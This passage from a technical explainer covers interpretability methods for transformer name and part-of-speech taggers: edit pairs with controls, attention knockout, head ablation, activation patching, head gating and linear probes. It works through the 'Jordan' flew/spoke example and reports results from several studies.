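$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.29 \text{ to } 0.42$$

The interval assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs contained only 20 different names, results for the same name would tend to agree and the true uncertainty would be larger.

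In the other 130 pairs, the tagger gives both sentences the same label, so at least one of the two labels is wrong. The tagger may still use the cue in some of these pairs. If the probability of LOC falls from 0.99 to 0.60 when "flew" becomes "spoke", the tagger is responding to the edit even though the label stays the same. It therefore responds to the edit in at least 35% of all pairs.

Responding to an edit is not the same as using the cue, because some taggers change their labels after almost any edit. A control edit measures this. In each first sentence, one replaces a word that shouldn't matter, for example "May" with "June". Suppose that this changes 10 labels:

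| | Control edit changes the label | Control edit does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cue edit changes the label** | 4 | 66 |
| **Cue edit does not** | 6 | 124 |

The cue edit changes 35% of the labels and the control edit changes 5%, a difference of 30 percentage points (95% interval about 23 to 37). Changing the cue therefore affects the tagger's labels much more than an arbitrary edit does. If the control edit had changed 30% of the labels, the difference would have been only 5 points, and most of the changes after the cue edit could have been due to instability.

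This control doesn't change the verb, so it can't show whether the tagger reacts to any change of verb. A stricter control replaces "flew" with "travelled", which has nearly the same meaning, in the same position. If "travelled" changes as many labels as "spoke" does, the tagger is sensitive to the word at that position but doesn't distinguish travel from conversation. Counting only changes from LOC to PER also helps, since a tagger that changes LOC to ORG has responded to the cue but chosen the wrong label.

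The 200 pairs also provide a test of an attention map. If the weight from "Jordan" to "flew" is higher in the 70 pairs where the label changed than in the other 130, the weight is some guide to when the tagger uses the cue. If the weight is about the same in both groups, a reader can't use a bright cell to tell which labels depend on the cue.

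## Blocking attention, removing heads and restoring internal states

If a tagger labels "Jordan" LOC in "We flew to Jordan in May" and PER in "We spoke to Jordan in May", its label depends on the verb. The two labels don't show how information about the verb reached the name, and a bright cell in an attention map only suggests a possible route. Researchers can test whether the model uses that route by intervening while it runs, mainly by blocking attention between two words, replacing a head's output, or copying in internal vectors from another sentence.

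### Attention knockout

An attention knockout tests whether the label depends on information that passes directly between chosen pairs of positions. It blocks attention between those pairs in chosen layers, and the output is measured again. Researchers usually block a pair by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax in every head. This makes its weight zero and increases the other weights in the row so that they still sum to one, as in Serrano and Smith's deletion test.

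The growth of the other weights could itself change the label. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this growth in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* by setting the weight to zero after the softmax. The table shows both versions applied to the earlier made-up row for "Jordan" in "flight to Jordan".

| Version | flight | to | Jordan | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (1.42, 0.58) |
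| Blocked before softmax | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | (0.27, 1.73) |
| Blocked after softmax | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (0.09, 0.58) |

Blocking attention before the softmax triples the contributions from "to" and "Jordan", while blocking it afterwards leaves those contributions unchanged but shrinks the output as a whole. Both methods have side effects, so a result that holds with both is more reliable.

A knockout is narrower than Value Zeroing, which hides a token from every position in a layer, and it measures the effect on the label instead of the change in a vector. Information can also still travel indirectly after a knockout, so "flight" can still reach "Jordan" by way of "to".

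A study by He and colleagues found that blocking some attention links in Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right language model, can strongly affect the attention weights on other links in later layers. Their prompts introduce a person by name and then ask for the name. The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five kinds of prompt, it often gave a wrong name or none at all, and the answer position's attention to the name dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers restored those weights to their original values, nearly all the answers referred to the right person again.

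### Head ablation

Head ablation tests whether the label depends on anything that a head does. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many tokens. Mean ablation is usually the better choice. Some heads add nearly the same vector in every sentence, for example by attending to a sink, and later layers have learned to work with that constant. Zeroing such a head removes the constant and may damage the labels even though the head carried no information about the sentence. (The constant attention maps of Hassid and colleagues are a milder change than either, because the value vectors still come from the sentence.)

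Both kinds of ablation remove what the head does at every position. If ablating a head changes the label of "Jordan", the cause could be the attention shown by the bright cell between "Jordan" and "flight", or something the head does elsewhere in the sentence.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which internal vectors are enough to restore an output. One runs the tagger on "We flew to Jordan in May" and saves its vectors. One then runs it on "We spoke to Jordan in May" and, at one position after one layer, replaces the vector with the saved one. Let $m$ be the score for LOC minus the score for PER. The restoration is

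$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{spoke}}}{m_{\text{flew}} - m_{\text{spoke}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 in the "flew" sentence and −2 in the "spoke" sentence, and copying the vector at "Jordan" after layer 8 raises the −2 to 2.5. The restoration is then 4.5/6, or 0.75. At the input, the two runs differ only at the verb, so the restoration is 1 for copying the verb's vector and 0 for copying the vector at "Jordan". After the last layer, these values are swapped in a tagger without a CRF, because the classifier uses only the vector at the name. In between, the restoration moves from the verb to the name, which shows in which layers the context reaches the name's vector.

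A patch can trace only what differs between the two runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, demonstrate this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". When they changed the second "John", patching missed at least two of the three heads that earlier work had found to copy the answer. Patching those heads restored the answer when they changed the first two names and left the second "John" alone. In a tagger, researchers can trace the cue by swapping "flew" for "spoke", or the name by swapping "Jordan" for another name.

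### Controls

All three interventions put the network into states that it never met in training, so a label may change simply because the network is damaged. The Alignment Forum post *how to think about activation patching* warns that performance can collapse for such "boring reasons". Each of these controls rules out a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
| --- | --- |
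| Block other pairs of positions in the same layers | Any blocking there would change the label |
| Ablate equally many random heads | Losing that many heads is enough, whichever they are |
| Choose layers and heads on some data and test them on other data | The search found a lucky match |
| Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs | The intervention broke the model |

As a control for patching, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares two sources for the copied vectors, one matched to the input and one that follows the same rule but contains different words. If the second source also restores the output, the vectors must carry something more general than particular words. For "Jordan", one could replace its vector with the one for "Florence" in "They drove to Florence in June" and see whether the label becomes LOC.

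### Option names and descriptions in Laya

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives a detailed comparison of attention weights with interventions in an encoder. The model, Laya, answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the final vector at that marker. The encoder is ModernBERT-large, which has 28 layers (numbered from 0) with 16 heads each.

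Like a B-I-O tagger, Laya is a bidirectional encoder that reads off scores at several tokens in one pass, and those scores depend on the information each token has received from the others. This makes it a reasonable model for testing whether attention weights show where the information comes from, although it doesn't label words and its options compete for a single answer. One difference affects the numbers. A marker in Laya has no content of its own, so all its evidence has to arrive through attention, whereas a word that a tagger labels, such as "Jordan", also provides evidence through the residual connection, which no knockout can block.

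Khan and colleagues created conflicts in 951 questions by moving each option's name to the next option's description, which resembles putting a typical person's name after "The flight to". Their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name in 58.8% of the conflicts and the one with the right description in 33.1%. On the original questions it was right 86.4% of the time. Deleting all the descriptions lowered that accuracy by 2.6 points, and replacing all the names with letters lowered it by 1.2 points. Because the model does almost as well with either names or descriptions alone, accuracy on ordinary questions can't be used to tell which one it follows.

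They then blocked attention from the markers in layers 14 to 17, using a sample of 320 questions.

| Attention blocked in layers 14–17 | Follows the name in conflicts | Correct on original questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
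| Marker to the text | 67.5% | 90.3% |

Only the first two knockouts have much effect, and they work in opposite directions. The markers draw on both the name and the description in these layers, and the model follows the stronger evidence. The result also holds on two test sets of options that were not used to choose the layers, where name-following fell from 75.0% to 19.4% and the share of correct descriptions rose from 23.1% to 77.5%. If the knockout had merely damaged the model, it would not have switched so consistently to the other source of evidence.

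The bottom row of the table shows why a knockout with no effect does not prove that a model ignores the blocked text. Laya answers questions about a text, yet blocking attention from the markers to the text changes nothing, even in all 28 layers. Since the right answer depends on the text, the information must take another route. The words of the names and descriptions can attend to the text and carry information from it to the markers, and two further attention layers after the encoder could also supply it. Blocking attention from "Jordan" to "flight" in every layer might likewise leave a tagger's label for "Jordan" unchanged. Removing the influence of "flight" completely would require blocking attention to it from every other position.

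Layers 14 to 17 also do not carry all the information about the names that reaches the markers. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions and left only the names, the model answered 83.8% of the 951 questions correctly. Blocking the names in those four layers reduced this to 61.5%, and blocking them in all layers reduced it to 12.7%. The information that gets through outside the four layers therefore determines many answers when there is no description to compete with it.

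Another version of the model, trained with shuffled names, had learned to rely on the descriptions. It followed the name in only 11.2% of the conflicts in the sample. Blocking the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised this to 55.9%. The model could still use names, but the training had made the descriptions count for more. A tagger trained to use context might similarly keep its memorised labels and fall back on them when a sentence has no clear cue.

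### Attention weights compared with effects

Khan and colleagues compared the attention weight from markers to names with the effect of blocking attention or ablating heads. Over 13 windows of four layers each, the rank correlation between the average weight and the effect of blocking was 0.73. Neighbouring windows share two layers, so there are fewer than 13 independent points, and they call the result suggestive. Over the 448 single heads, the correlation between the weight and the effect of mean ablation was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11.

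A few heads show what a correlation near zero means in practice. The effects are percentage points of name-following on 80 conflict questions.

| Head | Weight from marker to name | Fall in name-following after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 16, head 3 | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 0.0% | 8.8 |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Layer 21, head 14 | 73.6% | 2.5 |
| Layer 13, head 4 | 51.3% | 1.2 |

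The two largest effects are equal, although one head puts most of its attention weight on the name and the other puts none there. With 80 questions, 8.8 points is only seven answers, and Khan and colleagues say that the effects of single heads are within the noise. The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. Before ablation, the option with the right name scored on average 7.5 higher than the option with the right description. Ablating head 3 of layer 16 halved that lead to about 3.7, but in most questions the lead did not change sign.

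The contrast between 0.73 and 0.01 is partly due to how the tests work. The knockout removes only attention from markers to names, so where that attention is zero, the effect must also be zero. Ablation removes everything a head does, including its work at other positions, so head 4 of layer 15 can matter even if no marker attends to a name through it. A fairer test would block attention from markers to names in one head at a time. But people reading a heat map usually infer a head's importance from one bright cell, and on this evidence that inference is unsafe.

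Removing many heads at once is also an imprecise way to stop the model from reading names. Khan and colleagues ranked the heads on two sets of options and measured name-following on the other two. For comparison, they used five random selections of heads. The accuracy figures cover original questions from all four sets.

| Heads ablated | Follows the name, top-ranked heads | Follows the name, random heads | Accuracy, top-ranked heads | Accuracy, random heads |
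| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| 80 | 29.4% | 66.8% | 41.9% | 85.2% |

Without ablation, the model follows the name in 75.0% of these conflicts. Removing the top 40 heads clearly has more effect than removing random ones, but it lowers accuracy by nearly 16 points. The knockout in layers 14 to 17 reduced name-following much further, to 19.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Blocking a single link is therefore a better first test of a hypothesis about that link than removing whole heads.

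### When the name reaches the marker

In the patching experiment, Khan and colleagues copied vectors from the run with the original names into the run with the moved names. The table gives restoration on the option sets they used to choose layers and heads.

| Vectors copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
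| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Descriptions | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 12, repairing the markers is useless because they go on to read the misplaced names anyway. After layer 16, most of what the score needs is already at the markers, and repairing the names comes too late. On the held-back option sets the markers reach 0.70 at layer 16 and 0.96 at layer 20. The knockout had pointed to the same layers by a different method, which makes both results more credible. (For the names, the researchers could copy vectors only where the old and new names had the same number of tokens, which was true of 86% of the options.)

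The values for the descriptions are near zero because the descriptions are the same in both runs, so patching their vectors restores almost nothing. The model does use the descriptions, since blocking them had a clear effect, but someone who had run only the patching could easily have concluded that it ignores them.

Before the experiments, Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 predictions based on the layout of the input and on what is known about encoders like BERT, and nine were wrong. They had expected the markers to receive information from the names in the first third of the network. They had also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect of all the heads that favour the name, but the actual share was 29%. The failures suggest that even specialists can't safely guess which layer or head to plot, though they don't weaken the measurements.

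The data and the choice of models limit how far the findings generalize. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, although a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels. There are only four sets of options, the inputs average 101 tokens, and every version tested has the same architecture.

### Heads that attend to the cue without affecting the output

A second comparison comes from translation, where the cue is much like "flight to". English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that link the pronoun to that noun. They tested whether the models preferred the right translation to others that differed only in the pronoun.

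Instead of removing a head, they set its weight on the cue to a chosen value $C$. For a cue of one token, the new score $s_{\text{cue}}$ has to satisfy

$$e^{s_{\text{cue}}} = \frac{C}{1-C}\sum_{k \neq \text{cue}} e^{s_k}$$

The other scores don't change, so the other words' weights stay in the same proportion to each other. In "flight to Jordan", setting $C$ to 0.01 for "flight" changes the weights from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72. Setting it to 0.99 leaves a total weight of 0.01 for the other two words. Accuracy should fall at 0.01 if the head helps the model by attending to the cue, and rise at 0.99 if attending more strongly would help more.

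Some heads affected accuracy as their attention suggested. In a small English–German model, one decoder head attended to the cue, and setting its attention weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, while setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5. But in the larger NLLB-200 model, only one encoder head clearly linked the pronoun to its noun when translating into German, and changing its weight made no difference. For French, several encoder heads attended to the cue, but changing their weights had no effect either. A heat map of any of these heads would have looked like good evidence that the model used the cue there.

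Conversely, one decoder head in NLLB-200 paid little attention to the cue, but forcing it to attend to the cue improved German accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Mąka and colleagues then trained selected heads of the small model to attend to the cue, which raised accuracy by up to 5 points.

They interpret the heads that attend to the cue but don't respond as serving purposes other than choosing the pronoun. That is possible, but they changed these heads one at a time, so another head may have supplied the same information.

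### Redundant heads

Suppose a tagger labels "Jordan" as LOC if the LOC score is above 1, and two heads each add 2 to that score using information from "flight". Removing either head leaves a score of 2, so the label stays the same and both heads look irrelevant. Removing both leaves 0, and the label changes. *how to think about activation patching* describes this as a circuit of the form "A OR B". If the tagger needed a score above 3, the circuit would be "A AND B". Removing either head would then change the label, and either experiment alone would suggest that a single head was responsible. Removing one head at a time can therefore understate its role, and the separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing the heads together.

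Transformers often perform nearly as well after many of their heads are removed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation system and lost only 0.15 BLEU. *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021) reports that removing a random half of the model's heads lowered accuracy by an average of about 2% on four language-understanding tasks. Neither result proves that the removed heads were unused, because the remaining heads may have been able to do the same work.

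*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by adjusting all the heads at once. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains only the gates, so that the frozen model predicts the correct text as well as possible. The gates are trained twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times helps with the task ("facilitating"), and one whose gate stays low both times makes performance worse ("interfering"). A head is irrelevant if its gate is high in the first case and low in the second.

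They repeated the procedure ten times from different starting points. The table gives the share of facilitating heads in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Common sense | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 24.6% | 75.1% |

For syntax, two thirds of the heads belong to at least one sufficient set, meaning one that the model can work with alone, but hardly any are indispensable. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several such sets and that a head's role depends on which others are active. So whether a given head reads the cue may depend on which other heads remain. A single run of the method finds only one set, so it would not have revealed this.

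These are left-to-right language models, but one could fit gates to a tagger by using the probability of the correct labels. A second version of the method, which trains the gates to keep one ability and remove another, would be even more useful there. In one test, the gates removed the ability to turn a singular into a plural when told to (from 98% to 0%) but largely kept the ability to do so from examples (from 98% to 92%). When the gates were trained to remove the ability to learn from examples instead, the ability to follow the instruction also fell, from 98% to 21%. With a tagger, one could try to keep the correct labels for names like "Baghdad" and lose those for names like "Jordan", to see whether separate heads handle the context.

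Layers can be redundant too. Khan and colleagues copied parameters from the version of Laya trained on shuffled names into their fine-tuned Laya. Copying layers 0 to 13 produced 66% of the reduction in name-following that came from copying all the parameters, and copying layers 14 to 27 produced 65%. These add up to 131%, so neither figure can be the fraction of the change located in those layers.

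### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell from the vector at "Jordan" whether the verb was "flew" or "spoke", information about the verb has reached the name, but the label doesn't necessarily depend on that information. Nam and colleagues make the same objection to probes in general.

Even the claim that a model's internal states contain the information needs a control, because a probe can learn the task by itself. Khan and colleagues use a control task from Hewitt and Liang, similar to Zhao and Bethard's, in which each name gets a random class and the probe has to predict that class instead of the real one. If a probe scored 90% on the real classes and 85% on the random ones, most of its success could come from memorising which vector goes with which answer, and only the 5-point difference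 would be evidence that the model encodes the information.

In Laya, a probe can identify an option's name from the vector at its marker with at least 90% accuracy from layer 0 onwards. But blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 0 to 7 changes name-following by at most 0.6 points. The model's answer depends mainly on the information the marker receives through attention from layer 14 onwards.

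A different probe, which predicts whether an option carries the correct name, fits the knockouts better. Khan and colleagues compared it with a probe that predicts whether the option has the correct description, training both on two sets of options and testing them on the other two. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a correct option above an incorrect one. From layer 16, the name probe's AUC was at least 0.1 higher. So a probe can agree with the interventions if it targets a property close to the decision, but researchers would need the interventions to identify that property.

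The same probes found information about the correct description at the markers, but the evidence from the name usually overrode it. At its best layer, the probe for the description reached an AUC of 0.91, close to the 0.94 for the name, yet the model chose the correct description in only 23.1% of the conflicts in the test sets.

To test for use directly, one can erase what the probe reads. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, one replaces each vector $x$ by

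$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

After this change, the probe has nothing left to read along $u$. Khan and colleagues did this at every marker in windows of four layers, and name-following stayed at exactly 75.0%. They do not conclude that the model doesn't use the direction. The erasure changed the lead of the name over the description by an average of only 0.11, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.20. The lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 18, so neither edit could have changed many answers. The model may store the name in many directions, with the probe finding only a weak one. A better test would erase all of them together, after first checking that the edit is strong enough that it could change answers.

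### Experiments on taggers

Researchers have removed heads from taggers, but few, if any, published experiments use knockouts or patching on fine-tuned part-of-speech or name taggers. Most evidence about these methods comes from language models, translation systems and models like Laya.

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder with 144 heads, to tag parts of speech in English, and then tested it in 13 languages. For each language they estimated every head's Shapley value, which here is the average change in accuracy when the head is added to a random group of other heads. This partly accounts for redundancy, because it measures each head's effect with many different sets of other heads missing. They then removed the heads that appeared to lower accuracy, without retraining the model.

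English and six other languages had no such heads to remove. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised the Chinese score, to 55.3%, although Held and Yang write that random removal is ineffectual or harmful. About 5 of the 12 points may therefore have little to do with which heads they chose. The control supports them better in Arabic, where removing the chosen heads raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.6% and removing random ones lowered it to 74.3%.

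These experiments don't isolate context use. A head that combines the pieces of a rare word can affect a part-of-speech tagger's accuracy as much as one that reads the neighbouring words. Separating the two would require scoring ambiguous words like "book" apart from words that nearly always have the same tag.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, identify a set of heads for parts of speech in GPT-2, but their task has no sentences. The prompt is a list such as "tree: noun; run: verb; quick: adverb; fluffy:", which the model has to continue with "adjective". The heads therefore can't be using a sentence around "fluffy" to choose its tag.

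The pairs with "flew" and "spoke" already meet the requirements for a knockout or a patch in a name tagger: a known cue, a label that should change and the same number of words. One should check that the verbs also split into the same number of pieces. The knockout would first block attention from the name to the verb and, as a control, from the name to "May". It would then block attention to the verb from every other position too, so that information about the verb can't reach the name indirectly. Names like "Baghdad" should keep their labels throughout. If they don't, the knockout has probably damaged the tagger.
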